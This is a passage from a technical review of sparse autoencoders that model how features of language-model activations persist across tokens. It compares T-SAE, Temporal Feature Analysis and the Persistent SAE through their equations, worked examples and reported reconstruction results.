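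So without a temperature the loss can never get close to zero, and it can reward a perfect code over a constant one by only about 2. In a large batch the loss is nearly linear. Apart from a constant, each of its two sums is close to

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{ii} + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}$$

which is the average similarity over all pairings minus the average similarity between neighbours. Bhalla and colleagues propose a linear loss of this kind as future work, because it may suit sparse, non-negative codes better and train faster. With a large batch, their printed formula is already close to it.

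A weaker loss may not be a drawback. Two non-negative codes have a similarity of zero only if they share no active features, so the ideal solution under this loss would give two physics articles in the same batch entirely different high-level features. A low temperature concentrates the penalty on the most similar codes from other texts, and those texts will often be on the same subject. Without a low temperature, the penalty spreads almost evenly over the batch, and each code from another text has very little effect.

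### Training setup and reconstruction cost

Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on text from the Pile, using layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The dictionaries had about 16,000 features, 20% of them high-level, and BatchTopK kept an average of 20 features active per token. They chose these settings to match SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts public SAEs. An auxiliary loss helped revive features that had stopped firing.

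The contrastive loss had a weight of 1.0, which is hard to transfer to another model because the two losses scale differently. If activations double in magnitude, the squared reconstruction error quadruples for the same relative accuracy, while the cosine similarities stay the same.

Luo and colleagues later trained their own T-SAEs on the same two models and layers, with the same split and budget. The table gives both sets of results. "Live features" are those that fire at least once on the test data.

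| Model | SAE | FVE, original | FVE, retrained | Live features, original | Live features, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.94 | 84% | 91% |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.92 | 89% | 96% |
| Pythia-160M | T-SAE | 0.94 | 0.93 | 87% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.73 | 66% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.72 | 76% | 87% |
| Gemma-2-2B | T-SAE | 0.75 | 0.70 | 78% | 75% |

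In the original results, the T-SAE's fraction of variance explained (FVE) is at most 0.01 lower than either alternative's. The Matryoshka SAE is the fairest comparison because it has the same two-level split and lacks only the contrastive loss. On Gemma-2-2B, the two have the same FVE.

The retrained T-SAE does worse on Gemma-2-2B. Its FVE is 0.03 below that of the BatchTopK SAE, and a quarter of its features never fire. Part of this gap may arise because Luo and colleagues trained each SAE on the same number of tokens, about 500 million. If their T-SAE uses the published loss, only the current token in each pair counts towards reconstruction, so it learned to reconstruct from half as many tokens as the other SAEs.

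Training features to stay steady can be expected to reduce reconstruction quality somewhat. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a contrastive loss and a 20:80 split to a video model, and describes the contrastive and Matryoshka terms as competing with reconstruction for a limited number of active features. In that model, adjusting the contrastive weight or the temperature trades faithful reconstruction against codes suited to a task.

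Bhalla and colleagues also measured feature absorption. The average rate was 0.24 for the T-SAE and 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of 0.16. They write that the T-SAE has fewer split features, but their table shows slightly more, 2.19 versus 1.96 for the Matryoshka SAE.

They trained a T-SAE on their largest model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for 20% of the usual number of steps. A two-dimensional plot of the T-SAE's codes looked similar to the plots for the smaller models, which is only weak evidence that the method scales.

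### Changing one part at a time

Bhalla and colleagues also trained variants of the Pythia-160M T-SAE that each changed one part of the design. They compared the variants partly with probes, simple classifiers that each predicted a token's label from five features. The test text came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the labels were the token's part of speech, the question it came from, and that question's subject. The figures are differences from the standard T-SAE.

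| Change | FVE | Live features | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% high-level features | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| 50% high-level features | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Random earlier token as partner | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Squared difference in place of the contrastive loss | +0.01 | +0.06 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

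These figures have no error bars, so changes of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise. The larger changes show a trade-off. With half the dictionary in the high-level group, the codes are better for identifying the question and worse for identifying the part of speech, while reconstruction is almost unchanged. The choice of 20% therefore reflects a preference about what the features should capture, and a different application might need a different split.

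Replacing the previous token with a random one from fewer than 25 tokens back has a similar effect. Adjacent tokens often belong to the same phrase, so a code can match its neighbour by recording something about the phrase, but this is less likely to work over a longer gap. The change helps tell questions apart but doesn't improve accuracy on their subject. This makes sense because the loss trains a code to pick out its own text from a batch of others, and slightly discourages codes from showing that two different questions are both about medicine.

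The squared-difference variant replaces the contrastive loss with

$$\alpha \|z_t^{(i)} - z_{t-1}^{(i)}\|^2$$

which pulls neighbouring codes together without comparing them with other texts. It did worse on both subject and question, which is the best evidence in the paper that the comparison with other texts helps.

The high-level codes in this variant did not collapse into a constant. $L_H$ probably prevents this, because a group that gives every token the same code can't reconstruct different activations. Collapse would be more likely with a heavier penalty. Reconstruction was slightly better and more features were live. Oddly, the high-level features were less steady than those of the Matryoshka SAE, which has no penalty on change. Bhalla and colleagues don't explain why.

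### Versions of the method

The idea first appeared in *Leveraging the Sequential Nature of Language for Interpretability*, at a 2025 ICML workshop. The abstract describes the model of how text arises and an SAE built on it, with "minimal loss in performance", but does not mention a contrastive loss. Bhalla and colleagues released the full paper as a preprint later in 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026. The reconstruction and ablation figures are the same in the preprint and the conference paper, so there is no sign that the method changed.

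Other groups' versions differ more. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained a T-SAE with 65,536 features on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base as a baseline for their own method. They placed the bias inside the reconstruction and used a temperature of 0.1. They also weighted $L_H$ by 0.2 and the other reconstruction loss by 0.8, whereas the published formula weights them equally. Luo and colleagues used 0.2 and 0.8 too, so the ratio may come from Bhalla and colleagues' released code. The lower weight on $L_H$ softens the hierarchy assumption, since a poor reconstruction by the high-level group alone adds less to the total loss.

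The version by Wang and colleagues may also work against temporal consistency. They compare each token with all the adjacent pairs in a batch and mention no exception for pairs from the same passage. A batch has 32,000 tokens, in passages of up to 512, so many of the pairs treated as unrelated come from the same passage. The loss then pushes apart, for example, the codes at tokens 150 and 200 of one passage, and the low temperature strengthens that push. Results for this baseline therefore may not carry over to the original T-SAE.

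All these versions fix the size of the high-level group before training. Luo and colleagues object that this builds the experimenter's expectations into the features. In the T-SAEs they retrained, the signal along high-level directions did not clearly last longer than the signal along low-level ones. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that a single split is coarse and suggest separate levels for books, paragraphs, sentences and tokens, although each additional level would need more memory and computation.

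## How can predictable context be separated from what a new token adds?

A trained T-SAE encodes each activation independently, whereas Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA) uses the preceding text every time it encodes a token. Lubana and colleagues designed TFA after measuring how strongly activations depend on earlier ones. It predicts part of the current activation from earlier activations, subtracts that prediction, and passes the remainder to an ordinary sparse encoder. In an article about photosynthesis, the prediction should represent the topic, and the sparse features should describe what the newest word adds.

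Lubana and colleagues call their method "Temporal SAE" in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper and "Temporal Feature Analysis" in the preprint. The public release of trained models on Neuronpedia, *Temporal Feature Analysis* by Lubana, Rager and Hindupur, also uses the preprint's name. The reconstruction results are the same under both names. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* by Bhalla and colleagues, also accepted at ICLR 2026, describes a quite different method, T-SAE. Luo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues mean T-SAE when they compare their own methods with a "Temporal SAE".

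### From earlier activations to two codes

TFA has a single dictionary $D$, whose columns are feature directions, and writes each activation as a sum of two parts:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

The predictive code $z_{p,t}$ comes from context and can have any number of active entries. The novel code $z_{n,t}$ is sparse and describes what the prediction missed.

To get the predictive code, TFA first converts every activation into dictionary terms, $u_s = \phi(D^\top x_s)$, where $\phi$ combines a linear map with a ReLU. It then applies attention, which in its standard form compares the current token with each earlier one and turns the comparisons into weights:

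$$a_{ts} = \frac{e^{(W_Q u_t)\cdot(W_K u_s)/c}}{\sum_{r<t} e^{(W_Q u_t)\cdot(W_K u_r)/c}}, \qquad z_{p,t} = \sum_{s<t} a_{ts}\, W_V u_s$$

The vector $W_Q u_t$ is the query, the vectors $W_K u_s$ are the keys, and $c$ is a scaling constant. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and earlier tokens whose keys match the query better get larger weights.

Lubana and colleagues describe the result as a convex combination, or weighted average, of past data. That is only loosely true if the value matrix $W_V$ can change the codes before averaging. Luo and colleagues found that the predictive code can have negative entries, which a plain average of ReLU outputs could not have.

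The novel code comes from an ordinary SAE encoder applied to the remainder:

$$z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D z_{p,t})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is TopK or BatchTopK. Training adjusts the dictionary and the attention module together to minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})\|^2 + \lambda R(z_{n,t})$$

The sparsity penalty $R$ applies only to the novel code. With TopK or BatchTopK, the limit on active features replaces it.

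TFA must be trained on whole passages, so individual tokens can no longer be shuffled. But the published equations use order only to separate earlier tokens from later ones. They contain no term for position, so rearranging the earlier activations would not change the prediction. Any finer information about word order has to come from the activations, where the language model has already encoded it.

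### A worked example

In a small example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The attention matrices leave codes unchanged, $c$ is 10, and the novel code is allowed one active feature. The two earlier activations are (4, 0) and (0, 4).

Suppose the earlier activations are (4, 0) and (0, 4) and the current one is (4, 1.25). Its dot products with them are 16 and 5. Dividing by 10 gives 1.6 and 0.5, whose exponentials, 4.95 and 1.65, normalize to weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The prediction is therefore 0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4), or (3, 1). Subtracting it from the current activation leaves (1, 0.25), and TopK keeps the larger entry. The table compares this case with one that has the same earlier activations but a different current one.

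| Current activation | Weights | Prediction | Remainder | Novel code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1.25) | 0.75, 0.25 | (3, 1) | (1, 0.25) | (1, 0) | (4, 1) |
| (1.25, 4) | 0.25, 0.75 | (1, 3) | (0.25, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 4) |

The squared error is 0.0625 in both cases. An ordinary TopK SAE with one active feature would reconstruct the first activation as (4, 0), with an error of 1.56. TFA does better here because it has a second code with no limit on its size.

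### Why this is not forecasting

The two rows of the table have the same past but different predictions, so the predictions can't be forecasts made before seeing the current token. In TFA, the query comes from the current activation, which therefore helps determine which parts of the past count as its context. If the current word is "leaves" and the text has used that word before, attention can pick out the earlier occurrence, and the "predictable" part may then include the word's identity.

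The current activation may influence the prediction even more than the equations imply. In their diagram of the method, Lubana and colleagues describe the predictable part as the projection of the current activation onto a direction obtained from context. A projection is the point along that direction closest to the activation, so the current activation would also set the prediction's length. In the first row of the example, the prediction would grow from (3, 1) to (3.975, 1.325), leaving a remainder of only (0.025, −0.075).

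Lubana and colleagues found that the predictive and novel parts have a similarity of −0.02 on all three kinds of text they tested, so the two are almost perpendicular. They take this as a sign that the parts capture separate information. But if the implementation uses a projection, the remainder is perpendicular to the prediction by construction, and the novel part approximates that remainder. The low similarity would then follow mostly from the design.

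Only so much can leak through the query, because the current activation can choose and scale material from earlier tokens but can't add a direction that none of them provides. Lubana and colleagues also trained a version that reconstructs from the predictive code alone. If attention could copy the current activation, this version would have almost no error, but it explained only 40% of the variance on web text.

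### What the objective still assumes

Lubana and colleagues criticised the independence assumption in ordinary SAEs. TFA keeps this assumption only for the novel codes, whose penalty is still a sum over tokens. The combined codes can be correlated because the predictive codes can be. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the novel parts need not be independent, and suggest that future versions allow some correlation between them.

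The assumption probably fails in at least two situations. The first token has no earlier context, so the novel code has to represent the whole activation, while later tokens have more context to predict from. The number of novel features needed should therefore fall over the first tokens of a text, which BatchTopK can adjust for but TopK can't. Surprises also tend to come in runs. If an English article switches to French, the first French word is new, but the second still follows hundreds of English words and only one French word. The same novel features may have to fire several times before the prediction adjusts to French.

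### Reconstruction on stories, web text and code

Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and three ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, using text from the Pile. They rescaled the activations to an average length of 1 and tested each method on simple stories, web text and computer code. They report both the fraction of variance explained (FVE) and the normalised mean squared error (NMSE), for which lower is better. NMSE usually means the squared error divided by the squared length of the activations.

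| Text | Measure | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Prediction only | TFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | NMSE | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.34 | 0.139 |
| Web text | NMSE | 0.19 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.36 | 0.139 |
| Code | NMSE | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.38 | 0.152 |
| Stories | FVE | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Web text | FVE | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Code | FVE | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

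By NMSE, TFA reconstructs stories slightly better than BatchTopK, web text equally well, and code slightly worse. Lubana and colleagues present this as a sanity check, and it does show that adding a prediction doesn't ruin the reconstruction. But the result is disappointing as a measure of what context contributes. TFA does no better on web text even though it has a dense code as well as a sparse one, and an attention module that an ordinary SAE lacks.

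The sparse codes also seem to have had a fairly large number of active features. In an appendix to the conference version, Lubana and colleagues plot this number against position on web text, and both the BatchTopK codes and TFA's novel codes have between about 160 and 260 active features per token, while much of the work described so far uses 20. With a couple of hundred features available, a sparse code can probably describe the context too, which leaves little for a prediction to add. Using fewer active features would be a harder test.

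The prediction-only version also suggests that the 80% from Lubana and colleagues' projection measurement is an upper limit. The figure for web text is 40% when a trained module has to find the weights, though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the methods and text samples differ.

### A large part that explains little

Lubana and colleagues then measured what each part of a trained TFA contributes by reconstructing activations from one part at a time.

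| Text | Share of norm, predictive | Share of norm, novel | FVE, predictive alone | FVE, novel alone | FVE, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 76.2% | 23.5% | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Web text | 80.5% | 19.5% | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Code | 74.2% | 26.0% | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

On web text, the predictive part accounts for about 80% of the reconstruction's norm (its length as a vector) but explains only 17% of the variance, while the much shorter novel part explains 66%. These add up to 83%, close to the 79% for both parts together, so the two parts overlap little in what they explain.

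Lubana and colleagues attribute the split to the difference between the two measures. The predictive part does most to reduce NMSE because a slow signal from the context dominates the average reconstruction. Variance measures change from token to token, which the novel part should capture. They also find it encouraging that the predictive share of the norm is close to the 80% from their projection measurement, but the match is probably a coincidence because the first is a share of length and the second a share of variance.

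A simpler explanation is that all activations share a large average component. Suppose the activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1). If the predictive part were (10, 0) for both, it would make up 99% of the squared length but explain none of the variance, all of which would come from the novel parts, (0, 1) and (0, −1). The predictive part would carry no contextual information, since it would be the same for every token in every text.

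Ordinary SAEs can store such an average in the decoder's constant offset, $b_{dec}$. TFA's published equations have no offset, and the description of training mentions rescaling the activations but not subtracting their mean. If the implementation follows the equations, one of the two codes must represent the average, and the predictive code can do so without using any of the sparsity budget.

The published results allow a rough estimate of the average activation's share of total squared length. NMSE divides the squared error by the total squared length of the activations, and 1 − FVE divides roughly the same error by only the part that varies around the average. Dividing NMSE by 1 − FVE therefore gives the share of squared length that varies. On web text, this is 0.139/0.21 = 0.66 for TFA and 0.36/0.60 = 0.60 for the prediction-only version, so the average would make up about 34–40% of the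 squared length. The same calculation gives about half on stories and about 40% on code.

If the predictive part got this average right and explained 17% of the remaining variation, its NMSE would be 0.83 times 0.60–0.66, or 0.50–0.55. The reported value is 0.49. A shared average can therefore account for most of why the predictive part has a good NMSE but explains little of the variance.

The average can't account for everything. It has 34–40% of the squared length, which is too little to supply 80% of the norm. A constant prediction would also explain none of the variance, whereas this one explains 11–17%. In their experiments on stories, Lubana and colleagues subtract the mean code before comparing tokens, and the predictive codes still differ from one event to the next.

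Another published figure doesn't fit the usual definitions. The novel part alone has a reported NMSE of 4.28 on web text, which would mean that its distance from the activation is more than twice the activation's length. The novel part would then have to be longer than the activation, and the predictive part longer still. Two nearly perpendicular vectors of those lengths could not add up to a good reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues must have normalised this figure in some other way, so any breakdown of the norm is provisional. Subtracting the mean activation and repeating the measurements would show how much of the predictive part reflects context.

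### How training divides the work

The loss depends on the sum of the two codes, so it doesn't determine how information is divided between them. The novel code can supply anything the predictive code leaves out, if the novel code's budget allows. On web text, the predictive part of the full TFA explains 17% of the variance, while the prediction-only version explains 40%. So the predictive code leaves out some of what attention can predict, and the novel code contains more than just new information.

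Lubana and colleagues describe training as a competition between the novel and predictive codes. Early on, the novel code accounts for most of the reconstruction, because reconstructing an activation is easier than predicting it. As the dictionary improves, the predictions get better, and after an unstable period the predictive code accounts for most of the reconstruction. Sometimes this abruptly reverses, and the predictive code no longer serves a purpose. The reversal was rare with Gemma models but common with Llama models until the researchers replaced TopK with BatchTopK.

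The predictive code also failed to dominate when they trained TFA on layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 81% of the way through the network. They suggest that deep layers discard context to focus on the next token, which would make ordinary SAEs a better fit there. This is hard to reconcile with Cagnetta and Acevedo, who found the strongest long-range correlations in the deepest layers, including in Llama-3-8B. Since either part of the split can dominate after training, the failure may be due more to the objective than to the layer.

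Lubana and colleagues propose a loss with separate terms, which could be written as

$$\|x_t - D z_{p,t}\|^2 + \|(x_t - D z_{p,t}) - D z_{n,t}\|^2$$

The left-hand term trains the predictive code to reconstruct as much as it can alone, much as the T-SAE trains its high-level features. The other term trains the novel code on what remains. This would define "predictable" more precisely, although the current activation would still supply the query.

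### The price of a dense code

TFA's predictive code is dense, so it can represent a passage-level feature such as "this text is in English" without using any of the sparsity budget. A dense code can also follow gradual change, since two unrestricted numbers can smoothly trace the circle in the earlier example.

TFA loses the short list of features that makes an SAE readable. Luo and colleagues trained TFA with a novel budget of 20 and counted about 2,660 active entries per token in the combined code on Pythia-160M and 3,680 on Gemma-2-2B. They then zeroed all but the entries that contributed most to each reconstruction.

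| Model | FVE, 20 entries | FVE, 80 entries | FVE, 320 entries | FVE, all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

With 20 entries, a BatchTopK SAE reached 0.93 and 0.72. Inspecting the 20 largest entries of a TFA code therefore reveals only a small part of what the decoder uses.

The number of active entries may exaggerate how complicated the predictive code is. If thousands of entries always rise and fall together, they carry no more information than one. Lubana and colleagues estimated the codes' effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions they use, and got 20–30 for the predictive codes and 390–410 for the novel ones. If they didn't subtract the codes' average first, a large shared average would lower the predictive figure. A few dozen numbers might still be enough to describe the context,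 but these would be combinations of dictionary entries, and no one has named them yet. For now, researchers mostly study the predictive code by comparing whole codes between tokens.

The two codes also tend to use different parts of the dictionary, although the objective doesn't require this. About 2,000 entries serve mainly the predictive code and about 8,000 mainly the novel one. In preliminary experiments, giving each code its own dictionary slightly lowered the overall loss.

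The usual tools for labelling features work on the novel code. Lubana and colleagues show selected examples of features for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang. In automated scoring, however, Luo and colleagues found novel features less interpretable than BatchTopK features, with scores of 0.74 against 0.91 on Pythia-160M and 0.78 against 0.87 on Gemma-2-2B.

TFA raises the same worry as a similar SAE proposed in 2024, which also uses earlier tokens. To explain why TFA produces a given predictive code, a researcher would have to interpret its attention module as well as the language model. With 16,384 features, that module adds about 1.07 billion parameters, as many as four square matrices with 16,384 rows each. It could probably be much smaller, since Lubana and colleagues got similar reconstruction after reducing the dimensions of the query, key and value matrices.

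## Can an SAE learn how long each feature lasts?

T-SAE and TFA both fix in advance which part of the code should carry context. The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues instead gives every feature a decaying memory and learns each decay rate by minimising reconstruction error, so any feature can become slow or fast.

### A decaying memory for each feature

The encoder is the same as in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. At each token, it turns the current activation into a sparse list of strengths, with $a_j(t)$ for feature *j*. The Persistent SAE then mixes each strength into a running average called the state, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from the state:

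$$h_j(t) = (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j(t) + \lambda_j\, h_j(t-1), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{dec}\,h(t) + b_{dec}$$

The coefficient $\lambda_j$ lies between 0 and 0.999, and the state starts at zero in every sequence. If every $\lambda_j$ were 0, the state would equal the current strengths and the model would be an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The memory adds one number per feature, or 16,384 in total, far fewer than TFA's attention module adds.

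Substituting the equation into itself gives

$$h_j(t) = (1-\lambda_j)\sum_{s \ge 0} \lambda_j^{\,s}\, a_j(t-s)$$

so a researcher can trace every entry of the state back to the exact tokens where that feature fired.

Suppose a feature fires once with strength 10 and then stays silent. The table shows its state at that token and at later ones. The half-life, $\ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda$, is the number of tokens it takes for the state to halve.

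| λ | At the firing | 1 token later | 7 tokens later | 100 tokens later | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 8.7 | 1.13 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.48 | under 0.0001 | 6.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.00999 | 0.00993 | 0.00905 | 693 |

The factor 1 − λ keeps the state from growing larger than the strengths that feed it, but it also makes the state small when the memory is long. The state sums to 10 over all tokens in every row, so λ controls only how thinly the SAE spreads an activation over time. Luo and colleagues write that they cap λ at 0.999 because a value of 1 would produce an unbounded sum. Under their equation, however, a value of 1 would make 1 − λ zero, and the state would stay at zero.

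The Persistent SAE is therefore only a partial version of the SAE proposed in 2024, which would activate "English" once and treat it as still applying. With λ = 0.999, a single firing would need a strength of 5,000 to give "English" a state of 5, unless larger decoder weights compensated. The memory is better suited to features that fire repeatedly. With λ = 0.9, a feature that fires with strength 10 on every fifth token has a state that settles between 1.6 and 2.4. The memory would turn the scattered firing that *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* describes for conceptual features into a fairly steady signal.

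### Why reconstruction can raise or lower λ

The training loss contains no term for steadiness. It can still set λ, because λ changes the state and so changes the reconstruction:

$$\frac{\partial h_j(t)}{\partial \lambda_j} = h_j(t-1) - a_j(t) + \lambda_j \frac{\partial h_j(t-1)}{\partial \lambda_j}$$

The first two terms give the immediate effect. When a feature has just become inactive, its previous state is larger than its current strength, so a higher λ increases the current state. If the activation still points along the feature's direction, the larger state reduces the error, and training raises λ. If it no longer does, the leftover state adds error, and training lowers λ.

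For example, suppose the activation's component along a feature's direction is 3 at one token and 2 at the next, and the sparsity budget lets the feature fire only at the first. Without memory, the best strength is 3, which leaves a squared error of 4 at the second token. With memory, λ = 0.4 and a strength of 5 give a state of 3 and then 1.2, so the error falls to 0.64. But if the component drops from 3 to 0, the SAE without memory has no error, while the SAE with memory has an error of 1.44 at the same λ and strength.

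The benefit depends on the limited budget, since a feature that could fire at both tokens would need no memory. The encoder also receives only the current activation, not the state, so it can't leave out what the state already supplies. A long memory would probably add little anyway, since Luo and colleagues' earlier correction experiment produced only small gains.

### What 256-token sequences can establish

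Luo and colleagues trained on sequences of 256 tokens. A half-life of 256 tokens corresponds to λ ≈ 0.997, so at any higher λ, a state decays by less than half over a full sequence. At λ = 0.999, the half-life is 693 tokens, and a state loses only 23% of its size over 256 tokens. Even if training showed that such a slow decay helps within the sequence, that would not be evidence that the information is still useful 693 tokens later.

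Very slow features would also behave differently on texts longer than the training sequences. Because the state starts at zero, a feature with λ = 0.999 that fires at every token reaches only 23% of its full strength by the end of a training sequence. After 1,024 tokens it would reach 64%, a level the decoder was never trained on.

These problems turn out to matter little, because the learned memories are far shorter.

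### The timescales that training produced

On Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13 and the 95th percentile was 0.44. A half-life of one token requires λ = 0.5, so at least 95% of features lose more than half of their state by the next token. Luo and colleagues list examples of slow features, and the highest λ among them is 0.70 for Pythia-160M and 0.92 for Gemma-2-2B, which correspond to half-lives of about 2 and 8 tokens. They chose examples with high interpretability scores, so some other features may have longer half-lives.

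The median understates how much the SAE relies on memory. Luo and colleagues also found that about half of the state's total size carries over from the previous token in Pythia-160M, and 65–70% in Gemma-2-2B. If the total size stays roughly constant, this share equals the average λ weighted by each feature's state. The features that contribute most to the state therefore decay more slowly than the typical feature, although a λ of 0.7 still gives a half-life of only about two tokens.

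To check whether λ reflects real persistence, Luo and colleagues divided the features into five equal groups by λ and measured $R_j(\tau)$, the share of the rise along a feature's direction that remains τ tokens after the feature fires. In both models, groups with higher λ retained more of the rise across the lags tested. So the features that training made slower also have directions that persist longer in the language model.

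The agreement is only in rank order. A feature with λ = 0.92 keeps less than 0.5% of its state after 64 tokens, whereas in ordinary SAEs the median signal along feature directions remained above zero after 512 tokens. This could be because the language model keeps renewing the signal and the encoder keeps firing the feature. The SAE's memory would then only need to cover the gaps between firings. λ measures how long an old firing remains useful when the current activation is also available, which can be much shorter than the topic lasts.

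### Do the results depend on the training setup?

Luo and colleagues varied several parts of the setup. The table gives the resulting distributions of λ, all for Pythia models.

| What changed | Median λ | 95th percentile of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values of λ (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or random) | 0.134–0.142 | about 0.46 |
| Training sequences, from 32 to 512 tokens | 0.122 to 0.151 | 0.394 to 0.502 |
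| Separate λ values, from 100 to one per feature | about 0.13 throughout | 0.18 to 0.44 |
| Language model, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters | 0.125 to 0.338 | 0.445 to 0.622 |

The results barely depend on λ's starting value, which suggests that the short memories aren't left over from initialisation. However, this check compares whole distributions of λ and doesn't test random seeds, so it doesn't show that an individual feature, such as one for cosmology, would get a similar λ in two separate runs.

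Making the training sequences 16 times longer raised λ only slightly. If many features needed a memory of hundreds of tokens, training on 32-token sequences should have produced a very different distribution of λ.

When features shared coefficients, fewer became slow. A single λ for the whole dictionary settled at about 0.04 during training. With ten values, λ was only loosely related to measured persistence, and the relationship became clearer with more values. This supports giving each feature its own coefficient.

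Median λ rose with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten models, including two from the Gemma 2 family and Llama-3.1-8B. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may devote more features to long-range dependencies. The fixed budget could also explain the trend. Activation vectors get longer as models grow, but every SAE had 16,384 features and a budget of 20. Having more to reconstruct with the same number of activations makes it more valuable to reuse earlier ones.

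### Reconstruction and steadiness

Even with the memory, the Persistent SAE reconstructs activations about as well as BatchTopK. Its fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.93 on Pythia-160M, against 0.94 for BatchTopK, and both reached 0.73 on Gemma-2-2B. The Persistent SAE fired slightly more features per token (22 to 23) than BatchTopK (19 to 20).

It is a little surprising that the memory doesn't improve reconstruction, since training could have pushed every λ towards 0 if memory were of no use. One possible reason is that less varied training batches cancelled out a small gain from the memory. Each training step used about 2,048 tokens from only eight sequences of 256, whereas the BatchTopK SAE learned from shuffled tokens. Training a BatchTopK SAE on the same unshuffled sequences would separate the two effects.

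The states of slow features (the 1% with the highest λ) are much steadier than the codes of other SAEs. Their smoothness score (lower is steadier) was 0.05 on Pythia-160M and 0.03 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.14–0.15 for ordinary SAEs. Part of this difference follows from the equation, which multiplies each new strength by 1 − λ. The strengths that feed the slow states were jumpier than those of ordinary SAEs, at 0.21 and 0.26, so the steadiness comes from averaging over time rather than from features that fire steadily.

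Training features and memories together still matters, because adding the same kind of average to an already trained BatchTopK SAE did not concentrate subject information in its slowest features.

### Which tokens trigger slow and fast features

Luo and colleagues compared the kinds of token on which slow and fast features fire. For each of the five groups of features and each category of token, they calculated

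$$U = \frac{\text{share of the group's firings that fall on the category}}{\text{share of all tokens that belong to the category}}$$

If nouns made up 25% of tokens but 30% of a group's firings, for instance, *U* would be 1.2.

Faster features tended to fire on nouns, while slower features tended to fire on punctuation and conjunctions. Luo and colleagues link this to other research finding that punctuation and function-like words carry a lot of information about the context. A comma has little meaning of its own, so context may make up more of its activation. A feature that fires there could encode the topic of the preceding clause, and its state would carry some of that information into the next few words.

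This analysis covers broad groups, and the slowest fifth of the dictionary includes many features with half-lives under one token. The analysis also pools all firings within a group, so a few very active features could account for much of the pattern.

The individual examples show a similar contrast. Slow features in Gemma-2-2B include one for cosmology (λ = 0.92) and one for ethnic conflict (0.82), while fast ones respond to the phrase "all of" or to "In" at the start of a sentence and have λ close to zero. The published numbers for Pythia-160M are slightly inconsistent. Luo and colleagues describe the slow examples as coming from the top 1%, but three of the five have a λ of 0.37 or 0.38, below the 95th percentile of 0.44.

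Fast features were easier to explain from the passages that activate them most. Their interpretability scores were 0.93 on Pythia-160M and 0.89 on Gemma-2-2B, against 0.84 and 0.79 for slow features. However, the judge model scored the momentary strengths, not the states the decoder uses. Separate tests are needed to determine whether those states track the subject of a text or help a monitor detect a prompt injection.

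### Limits of a fixed, separate memory

Each λ stays fixed after training. If a text switches from physics to cooking, the physics feature's state decays at the same rate as during a short gap in a physics discussion. A model could instead learn when to reset its state, but researchers would then have to interpret the resets too. With half-lives of a few tokens, the lack of a reset probably does little harm.

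The state is also less sparse than the strengths that feed it. On average, 476 features have a nonzero state at each token in Pythia-160M and 560 in Gemma-2-2B. Most of these values are small remnants of earlier firings, and reconstruction gets only slightly worse when the decoder uses just the 20 largest. This makes the state much easier to interpret than TFA's combined code.

Finally, each feature's state depends only on its own past, so a firing of "telescope" can't raise the state of "galaxy". To look for relationships between features, Luo and colleagues found the eight partners that most often fired within 16 tokens of each feature. The resulting groups had recognisable topics, such as sports, clinical studies and family. When one document followed another, a feature's partners were more active if the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. Luo and colleagues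 call this interaction, but the partners may be responding to the same topic without influencing each other.

They then tested whether links between features would improve reconstruction. Using an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, they let each past firing of a feature add the directions of eight other features to a later reconstruction. Adding the features with the most similar directions helped more than adding the partners, which did only slightly better than random features whose directions overlapped just as much. So the useful information from the past lies mostly along a feature's own direction, which supports the simpler design, at least for reconstruction.

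### Modelling influences between concepts

An earlier method makes those cross-feature links its main purpose. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, model the code at each token as

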